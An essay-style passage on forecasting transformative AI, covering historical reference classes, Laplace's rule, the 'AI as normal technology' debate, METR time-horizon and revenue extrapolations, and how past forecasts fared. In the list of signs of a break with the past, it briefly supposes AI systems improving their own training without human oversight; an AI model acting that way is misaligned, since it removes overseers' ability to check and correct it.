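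A less familiar comparison is with writing and printing. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, argue that steam amplified muscle while AI amplifies thought. In their model, cognitive output is

P = A·C^α·K^β·E^γ

where C is people's mental capacity, K is the knowledge they can reach, E is effort, and A is a constant. The exponents add up to 1. Writing and printing increased K, while AI multiplies C and E. Fang and colleagues call the result a revolution if AI raises the value of extra capacity and effort by more than a threshold, τ. If all three exponents are one third and AI doubles both C and E, that value rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. Since they do not say how large τ is, the model cannot tell a revolution from an ordinary improvement.

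Printing is still a useful case because its cultural and economic effects diverged. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that European cities with early presses grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than similar cities without them, although economists had found no trace of printing in measures of national productivity. AI's record so far fits this pattern, since writing has changed much faster than economic output. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* suggests another comparison. In *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell and three colleagues likened large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, which also organise information scattered among many people. Such institutions changed societies profoundly, but forecasters cannot derive a growth rate from them.

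### Comparisons that suggest upheaval

In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson described two million years of world output as a sequence of "growth modes". In his fitted curve, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every six years under industry. Each new mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. After another jump of that size, output would double every 9 to 16 days.

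The six-year doubling time comes from the curve, and the world economy has never grown that fast. If we start instead from the 23-year doubling time of the past century or so, the same jump gives a doubling time of one to two months, which is still far faster than explosive growth. Hanson said the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century, and a pattern with two jumps can't support a much stronger claim.

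David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, replaces the jumps with smooth acceleration. Leaving out random shocks, the growth rate g depends on the size of the world economy Y:

g = a·Y^B

Roodman's estimate of B is about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). Growth that feeds on itself in this way reaches infinity at a finite date T, and on the way there

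g = 1 ÷ (B × years left until T)

Roodman's fit to the data since 10,000 BC put T, the year in which the formula makes output infinite, at about 2047. By this formula the world economy should have been growing by about 8.7% in 2026 (1 ÷ (0.55 × 21)), roughly three times the actual rate. Something the model leaves out has held growth back for decades. Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable, not as a literal prediction.

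Estimates of ancient output are another weakness, because they are largely guesses. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that they are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from a few abrupt changes. Forecasts of acceleration have also failed before. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling of coal extraction, expected technological progress to approach infinity by 2025 at the latest.

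The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that every new technology builds on earlier ones, so the sequence as a whole keeps speeding up. A forecaster who follows him would study that sequence rather than single inventions like electricity. The US record does not fit this argument well, since economic growth stayed near 2% a year even as new technologies succeeded older ones several times.

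The effect of machines on horses reversed as the machines improved. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee pointed out in 2015 that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, while railways and the telegraph spread. People needed horses to carry goods to and from the stations. In 1900, sixty years of data would have suggested that machines increased demand for horses. Then engines became good enough for farm work and short journeys, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

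Steady employment today is therefore weak evidence against later displacement. The comparison has limits, though, because people can learn new work, own shares in the machines and vote for part of the gains, and customers prefer a person for some services. Most of these differences protect people's incomes more than their jobs.

A technology can be transformative without affecting economic growth. Nuclear weapons, for example, endangered civilisation while daily life went on for most people. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects, and with earlier computing for its pattern of adoption. Makrehchi notes that AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology, because nuclear fission requires rare materials, whereas copying an AI model is cheap.

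He also concludes from seven events, ranging from the invention of writing to the internet, that history has no example of a true singularity, because societies eventually absorbed every shock. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because one of the seven is the exchange of people, crops and diseases after Columbus reached the Americas in 1492. Many American societies did not survive that exchange, although European states absorbed it.

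### Laplace's rule

A forecaster who distrusts all these comparisons might simply count how long people have tried to build transformative AI without success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn such a count into a probability. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no successes, the chance of failure is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) on the next trial, (n + 2) ÷ (n + 3) on the one after, and so on. Multiplied together, most of these terms cancel, so the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is

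k ÷ (n + k + 1)

Researchers have worked on AI in the 70 years since the Dartmouth conference without producing transformative AI. If each year counts as one trial, the chance of producing it in the next ten years is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%.

Applied in 1956, the rule would have given a 91% chance of success within ten years (10 ÷ 11). Tom Davidson pointed to this kind of absurdity in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors, which was about AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people. He replaced Laplace's implicit 50% chance for the first year with an explicit probability p, which changes the formula to

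k ÷ (n + k − 1 + 1/p)

He preferred values of p between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, often using 1 in 300. He chose them by looking at how often researchers had achieved other ambitious goals and how often technology had transformed work, so his calculation again depended on reference classes.

The table shows the chance of success in the ten years from 2026. The last row counts research effort instead of years. It divides all effort since 1956 into 70 equal units and assumes effort keeps growing by 11% a year, so the next ten years contain 129 units.

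| Start of the count | Trials so far | Laplace's rule | Davidson's formula, p = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750, early industrialisation | 276 years | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| 1956, Dartmouth conference | 70 years | 12% | 2.6% |
| 2012, breakthrough in neural networks | 14 years | 40% | 3.1% |
| 1956, counting research effort | 70 units | 64% | 26% |

The starting date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule but hardly at all under Davidson's formula, where choosing a low p already assumes that success is rare. Dividing the same 70 years into months (12.5%) or decades (11%) also changes the answer little. Counting trials by effort instead of time changes it most, because the next decade will then contain more trials than the whole of the past.

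Using the same probability p for a year and for a unit of effort is crude, and Davidson chose a new value for each definition of a trial. His estimates of the probability of success by 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%, with a central estimate of 8%. Counting only calendar years gave about 4%. He intended these figures as a starting point, because the only fact about AI they take into account is that it has not yet succeeded.

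The choice of unit matters just as much for Hanson's growth modes. His data contain two changes of mode in two million years, so Laplace's rule, applied to years, gives a chance of about 0.003% that another will come in the next 23. But each earlier mode lasted roughly eight doublings of output, and the industrial one has had about eight so far. Two changes in 24 doublings give a chance of 3 ÷ 26, or about 12%, for the next doubling, which also takes about 23 years at recent growth rates. Doublings are the better unit if more people and more wealth produce more discoveries, which is the usual explanation for the acceleration.

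Laplace's rule also shows that false alarms prove little. If there have been five great scares about machines causing mass unemployment and none came true, the rule puts the chance that the sixth is real at 1 in 7. Many people nonetheless treat the record as conclusive.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for grouping AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades because organisations took decades to adapt to those technologies. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute presents this as a median outcome and gives no probabilities.

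Narayanan and Kapoor think people would still have work in a world with far more capable AI, because they would spend more time specifying tasks and checking the results, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to supervising machines. They also make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

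One reply is that slow adoption does not show that AI is a normal technology. Gradual effects would be evidence of how quickly firms, schools and courts change, but only weak evidence about the technology they are adopting. Tractors took decades to replace horses, but they still ended the horse's use as a working animal. Earlier general-purpose technologies extended what people could do with their minds, whereas AI might do the thinking itself. If so, the transition could be slow and still unprecedented. This is a good objection to the word "normal", but a weaker one to the forecast of slow effects, which could hold even if AI is a new kind of technology.

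A second reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also disputes the speed. The same group published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within a couple of years. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis, but that the boldest users set the pace. As evidence that doctors did not wait for their hospitals, it cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

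The group also thinks three kinds of users matter most: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few of the usual obstacles to adoption because they are lightly regulated and know how to use the tools. The group expects these companies' use of AI to start a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years of the response, which would make electricity a useless comparison. It also argues that learning from experience can be fast. Self-driving cars needed two decades, but some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so a more efficient AI might also learn much faster.

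Narayanan and Kapoor use past technologies to predict AI's economic effects, but they reject estimates of catastrophic risk from AI, arguing that the risk has no useful reference class. The AI Futures Project replies that this is inconsistent, because other harms that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously, such as the erosion of social trust, also lack a useful reference class.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They deny having sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones and classed AI as normal. They say only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology for readers who share their view of how technology affects society.

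That answer meets the objection that AI is a different kind of technology, but it weakens the forecast. If the claim is only that capability reaches society through products, habits and institutions, it does not imply how long the process takes. The prediction of "decades" is based on electricity and computers, so it still depends on AI resembling them in whatever made them slow to spread.

Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but only about 12% used it in 2024 to get a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Other uses included transcribing dictated notes. The 12% is so far from the 76% in the other survey that the two surveys must have differed in their questions or in the doctors they sampled, so neither settles how deeply AI has entered medicine.

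Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot remove external obstacles, such as regulation, by improving its own design. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They think any error would probably affect the whole thesis, because their view and the opposing one rest on different accounts of how technology changes society. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research therefore bears directly on whether electricity is a fair comparison, even though they do not regard self-improvement as the central question.

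Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the framework, and *At a glance* lists essays from 2026 that apply it to software engineers and legal services. The 2026 trials in which AI beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers challenge their prediction about persuasion but do not quite test it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that giving up a bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily, is not acting against one's own interests in the sense they mean. A fair test would need a larger sacrifice, which few ethics boards would allow.

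In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) accepts the comparison between AI and past technologies for jobs, since unemployment was below 5% and growth was average. He rejects it for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI developers don't know what their models will be able to do. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) similarly calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

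Narayanan and Kapoor, whose original essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published, replied to Thompson in May 2026 that they had always made two separate arguments. They base their argument about jobs on slow adoption, but attackers do not need to wait for organisations to change, so their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. They also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium that governments could control. Both sides thus accept that no single class of past technologies fits every effect of AI.

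### The dispute over method

Hanson had the same disagreement with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Both thought that AI might speed up growth enormously. Hanson, arguing from past growth modes, expected the whole economy to speed up together, because earlier innovations had spread among many competitors before any one group could take over. Yudkowsky thought a single AI able to improve its own design could leave everyone else behind. He saw no precedent for such an AI, because human brains of the same basic design had driven every earlier transition.

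Yudkowsky later argued that the outside view works when a new case is about as similar to past cases as they are to each other. Students in a 1994 study expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 55, so another student would do well to plan for 55. He thought a self-improving AI would not be similar to past inventions in that way. He also complained that people often say "outside view" to end an argument, when their opponents could justify a different reference class equally well. Hanson had the opposite worry, that a detailed story about how AI will behave may feel convincing without having been tested, while growth rates and market shares have a long record.

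In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, proposed that people stop using the phrase "outside view" and instead name the method they mean each time. He found that the phrase had come to mean many different things, including reference classes, extrapolated trends, deference to experts, averages of several models and corrections for one's own bias. The evidence that it improves forecasts comes mostly from one of these, good forecasters using base rates on short-term questions. People were citing that evidence to justify other methods that nobody had tested in the same way.

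The AI Futures Project draws an argument from the pandemic. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extended the early rise in coronavirus cases, with "base-raters", who noted that the world usually changes slowly. The growthers were right. In Kokotajlo's terms, they extended a trend while the base-raters used a reference class. One case is weak evidence about which method is right more often, and the group itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. The group is correct in its more careful claim that great uncertainty is no reason to assume that nothing will happen, though it is equally no reason to be sure that something will.

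### Criteria for a defensible class

A forecaster should decide which outcome to forecast before choosing past cases to compare with AI. For AI's effect on jobs, the relevant cases are machines that took over workers' tasks, including those that replaced horses. For its effect on economic growth, they are periods in which world growth changed or might have changed. For catastrophe, they are dangerous technologies. Cases that suit one of these outcomes don't necessarily suit the others.

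A fair reference class of general-purpose technologies would include every technology that informed people expected to spread across the economy within a few years of its first commercial use, whether or not it did. That would include nuclear power. Nobody seems to have built such a list for AI, although it would give a much less biased base rate.

The cases also need to share the cause of the outcome. In the standard explanation of long-run acceleration, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Growth stopped accelerating when richer families began to have fewer children. Electricity did not restore this loop because it could not produce ideas. AI might, if companies can use it to turn money directly into research. Whether AI belongs with electricity or with the great transitions therefore depends on how far it can replace researchers, and surface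 resemblance is a poor guide to that.

When more than one reference class remains plausible, the forecaster should use them all and state the weights. Suppose the chance of a new growth mode within 23 years is 12% based on the class of great transitions and zero based on the class of general-purpose technologies. The combined forecast is about 1% if the great transitions get a weight of 10%, and 6% if they get a weight of 50%. Two forecasters who publish these numbers can see that they disagree about the weight.

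Finally, the forecaster should say in advance what would move AI out of its class. Makrehchi proposes five signs of a break with the past:

- Simple models of scaling abruptly stop predicting how well AI systems perform.
- AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight.
- Harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can contain it.
- Chips, energy and data stop limiting progress.
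- Changes overwhelm labour markets, schools and law within months, when these would normally adapt over years.

Most of these signs are vague about amounts. AI already improves AI training, with people in charge, and forecasters could disagree about whether any given result counts as "materially" improving it. A forecaster could replace that word with a threshold and a deadline, such as AI completing a stated share of research with no person involved by a set date.

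## Extending trends, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters who distrust comparisons with steam or farming can extend a measured trend instead. They work in four steps:

1. Choose a series that researchers have measured repeatedly and that seems to drive the change.
2. Fit a curve to it, usually an exponential one.
3. Name the level at which transformation would follow.
4. Read off the date when the curve reaches that level.

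Data can guide the choice of series and curve, but the level is a judgment.

### A worked example with time horizons

The most popular series is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

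METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. It also gives more than one growth rate. The horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 88.6 days since the start of 2024. If H is today's horizon, L is the chosen level and D is the doubling time, the wait is

t = D × log₂(L ÷ H)

| Chosen level | Doublings needed | Date if D is 196.5 days | Date if D is 88.6 days |
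|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 2.9 | June 2027 | August 2026 |
| A working month (160 hours) | 4.9 | July 2028 | February 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | July 2030 | December 2027 |
| Ten working years | 11.9 | April 2032 | October 2028 |

The choice of doubling time changes the projected date for year-long tasks by two and a half years, and neither choice is clearly wrong. A short window of data captures a recent acceleration, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual model can change the slope.

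The starting point is uncertain too. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of 2.1 doublings, which equals six months of progress on the fast trend and more than a year on the slow one. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

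The series became unreliable in 2026 because, by January, few of METR's tasks were still too hard for the newest models. Only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. In March it corrected its method, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%, a small change equal to about one month of growth on the fast trend and two on the slow one. The larger problem came in May, when METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

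The fast trend reaches 16 hours in April 2026 and the slow one in October, so Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, fits the fast trend better. But Mythos came from an unusually large training run, and METR could only measure a lower bound for it, which is not enough to tell whether the trend is bending. Anyone who extends the trend today starts from that imprecise measurement.

Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. The AI Futures Project expects the curve to bend upwards. It argues in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite.

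Small changes in the doubling time greatly affect the forecast. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take ten times as long as the first, so the horizon would become infinite in April 2028 on the fast trend and April 2031 on the slow one. The measurements so far are too noisy to rule out a speedup or slowdown of this size.

### Extending revenue

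Revenue is a useful trend to extend because customers, not test designers, decide what counts. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model includes a simple version of this method. Leading AI companies then earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. If it only doubled each year, it would get there in 2038. The group calls this extrapolation a little silly because every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but still gives it some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

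By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had a more careful version, which ties revenue to capability instead of the calendar. The group found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

R = R₀ × 10^(Δ ÷ 15)

R₀ is current revenue and Δ is the number of points gained. The researchers then guess how much the leading company will be earning when it first has an "automated coder", which they define as AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

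Suppose the leading company earns $70 billion a year and the guess is $1 trillion. Its revenue would have to grow 14-fold, which takes a rise of about 17 points on the index. The index rises by about 15 points a year, so this would take about 14 months. The group expects revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, in which case it would take 16 to 20 months.

Actual growth has varied widely between companies. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's revenue tripled in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's grew ninefold in 2025 and then more than tripled in a single quarter. A forecaster who follows the leading company must therefore guess whether growth over the next few years will look like OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

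Tying revenue to capability lets the forecast change if, for example, companies build data centres more slowly. The forecast still leaves out other influences on revenue, such as profit margins and how much computing power companies reserve for customers. People also dispute whether revenue is evidence of what AI can do, because prices and adoption affect it as well.

The group makes a third forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It found that all three methods give similar dates for an automated coder, which it considers somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and accept that they may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views. The methods also rely on the same assumptions about how fast capability will grow.

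Their dates have also moved a good deal. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, a change they attributed more to better modelling than to new data. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### The missing link to society

The weakest step in extending a trend is naming the level at which transformative change would follow. Nobody has shown that a particular test score brings a particular change in wages, output or institutions. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Even an automated coder would replace only the programmers inside one company. A forecaster would still need to explain how that changes an economy in which most people do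 other work.

Comparing past rises in the horizon with past social effects is the natural way to test the link between them. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about 90-fold, from 3.5 minutes to 320, or six and a half doublings, and researchers still can't detect an effect on total employment. The effects may arrive only after some threshold, or the horizon may measure a skill that most employers do not need. Past data cannot distinguish these possibilities, so we cannot infer when transformation will happen from a forecast of when AI will complete year-long tasks.

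Some of the most informed forecasters also disagree on this point. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. Erdil doubts that benchmarks are strong evidence of progress towards such AI, so he can expect scores to rise quickly without shortening his forecast, and more good scores will not settle the disagreement.

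### Forecasts of capability

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record in such tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to reach their deadlines. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred on four AI measures, and specialists gave 24.6%. For the hardest of the four, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and specialists 8.6%.

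The same advance in language models lay behind all four misses, so they are not four independent failures. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real amount was 0.01 million. Over the 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. This supports trend forecasting, but only over two or three years, and the result is partly due to many of the questions being about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

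People close to the AI field did better over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the highest benchmark scores AI would reach by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half of the 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
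| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The low starting scores make the forecasts look a little more impressive than they were, since OpenAI announced much better results on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath while the survey was still new. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

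*AI 2027* is a scenario with dated predictions, which its authors have begun to grade themselves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

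The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected, so weighting each prediction equally raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%. By mid-2026 the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, but it had dropped some expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the higher figure does not show that progress had caught up with the forecast. The authors also chose the measures and graded their own predictions, though they published the spreadsheet for others to check.

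Even 65% is a good result for such an ambitious scenario, and much better than the tournament's superforecasters did on AI. Its forecasts about governments have been less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese state brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but its authors see no sign that this has happened.

### Forecasts of social effects

The best-known failed forecast is about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

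Ten years later, hospitals are still recruiting radiologists. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, employed 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Software did become good at spotting particular conditions on scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses, and faster readings can lead hospitals to order more scans. Hinton's main error was to predict how many people hospitals would employ from what AI could do.

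Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford made a much more systematic forecast in their 2013 paper *The Future of Employment*. With the help of machine learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. A statistical model then extended those judgments to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each required. They concluded that 47% of US jobs were in occupations that had a more than 70% chance of being automated, perhaps over the next decade or two.

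Later employment matches these probabilities poorly. The number of telemarketing jobs, rated at 99%, has fallen by more than half, but accountants and auditors, rated at 94%, grew from about 1.3 million in 2012 to about 1.6 million in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Total US employment has grown by more than 20 million since 2013. The forecast's second decade runs until 2033, so the forecast period has not ended.

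Frey and Osborne said they were estimating which jobs computers could do, not how many would disappear. Employment figures are therefore a fair test of the headlines about their paper, but not of the paper itself. But the paper's estimates of what computers could do also have problems. It gave writers and application software developers about a 4% probability of being automatable, because their work requires creativity. Within ten years, language models were writing prose and code, and economists are now looking for AI's first effects on young workers in programming, among other occupations.

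Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, issued the most prominent current warning in the spring of 2025. He said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. The five years end in the spring of 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. US unemployment was below 5% in 2025. In a labour force of some 170 million, a rise to even 10% would put about 9 or 10 million more people out of work.

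Payroll data show a shortfall of young workers in exposed occupations, but it is far smaller than the half Amodei warned of, and its cause is disputed. Amodei also said "could" without giving a probability, so his warning will be hard to grade even in 2030. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, forecast in August 2025 that unemployment would rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust, with no large fall in employment over the next decade, a longer period than Amodei's warning covers. The bank supported its forecast by noting that predictions of technology reducing the need for workers have a "poor track record". That is true, but such base rates mislead when a new case differs from the old ones.

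Some forecasts of AI's effects have been too low. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the total was $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The same forecasters overestimated how much the public would care, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

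### Whether accurate forecasters agree about the long run

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the most accurate short-term forecasters in its tournament shared a view of the distant future, which would be a reason to give that view more weight. It ranked participants by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the ranking with their estimates of various risks by 2100, including those from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

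This result is inconclusive because the least accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations below the most accurate one, and it is hard to find a correlation with accuracy when people barely differ in it. The resolved questions also covered only a couple of years and included topics such as the price of hydrogen, which may need different skills from judging AI. More questions resolve in 2030. Until then, neither optimists nor sceptics can cite this tournament as evidence that better forecasters agree with them.

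Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between forecasters did. The median of all participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median did not beat simple trend extrapolation.

### The pattern and what people remember

Since 2022, general forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do, while people close to the field have been roughly right about benchmarks a year ahead. Forecasts of effects on jobs, public opinion and governments have mostly been too early, but forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been too low. Revenue may differ because, like AI writing, it can grow before organisations change how they work.

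Kokotajlo's forecasting record fits this pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the remarkable accuracy of his 2021 blog post forecasting the next five years of AI. One of the few misses it lists is a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not happened. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also worked on *AI 2027*, so he had a reason to present its lead author's record favorably.

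The sample behind this pattern is small and biased toward memorable forecasts. Hinton's remark is remembered because he was famous, specific and wrong, while hardly anyone quotes the people who said in 2016 that hospitals would go on hiring radiologists. Kokotajlo's post is remembered because it was right, while many equally detailed forecasts from 2021 are now forgotten. Looking only at famous failures can make every warning seem foolish, and looking only at famous successes can make forecasters seem more reliable than they are.

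People also misremember what forecasters said. Many treat *AI 2027* as a flat prediction that superhuman AI will arrive in 2027. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes it as a scenario made as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but Lifland's median for superhuman coding was 2030. Similarly, Frey and Osborne's 47% was the share of jobs that computers might be able to do, but people came to remember it as the share that would vanish.

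People sometimes praise forecasts before the predicted date arrives. The AI Futures Project thinks that estimates based on the computing power of the human brain have a surprisingly good record. It cites Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. Hans Moravec, who pioneered the method, predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, then moved the date to 2040. The 2010 date was wrong, and the others look good only to people who already expect human-level AI soon. Henry Adams's date of 2025 has also passed, and few people now mention his forecast.

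Sets of questions that people answer in advance avoid most of these problems, because every answer counts, including the dull ones. Companies rarely make forecasts that can be checked this way. Anthropic partly did so when it predicted "powerful AI", roughly meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners across most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives the company some credit for making the prediction, restates it precisely enough that it could be proved wrong, and gives that version about a 6% chance of coming true.

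## How far the evidence should change a forecast

Employment and output have stayed close to their old trends since 2022, which should lower most people's forecasts of rapid economic transformation. How much it should lower them depends on what each person expected the early years of a transformation to look like, so two people who accept the same figures can reach very different conclusions without either making a mistake.

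### Updating on one observation

Suppose that in late 2022 someone gave transformative change by the end of 2032 a probability of 20%, and that by the end of 2026 there were no economy-wide job losses. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of no job losses if change is coming ÷ chance of no job losses if it is not)

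Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% forecast of transformative change gives odds of 0.25 (0.20 ÷ 0.80). If the chance of seeing no job losses by now was 70% with transformative change and 90% without it, the ratio of these chances is 0.78 (0.70 ÷ 0.90). Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives new odds of 0.19, so the forecast falls from 20% to about 16%. If the chance was only 20% with transformative change, the ratio is 0.22 and the forecast falls to about 5%.

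The gap between 70% and 20% can come entirely from beliefs about timing. Suppose the forecaster thought that the change, if it came by 2032, was equally likely to arrive at any point in the ten years. If job losses appear two years after the change, only a change in the first two years would have caused them by now, so 80% of the possible dates remain. If they appear four years before the change, only 20% remain. The table assumes that job losses from other causes, such as a recession, are equally likely either way.

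| When job losses appear | Arrival dates still possible | Updated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Four years after the change | 100% | 20% |
| Two years after | 80% | 17% |
| At the same time | 60% | 13% |
| Two years before | 40% | 9% |
| Four years before | 20% | 5% |

Someone who expected the change late in the decade should update by less than the table shows.

If seeing an effect would raise a forecast, not seeing it must lower the forecast by some amount. In the 70% version, job losses had a 14% chance of appearing and would have raised the forecast from 20% to 42.9%. Their absence, which had an 86% chance, lowers it to 16.3%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible forecasts average out at the original 20% (0.86 × 16.3 + 0.14 × 42.9).

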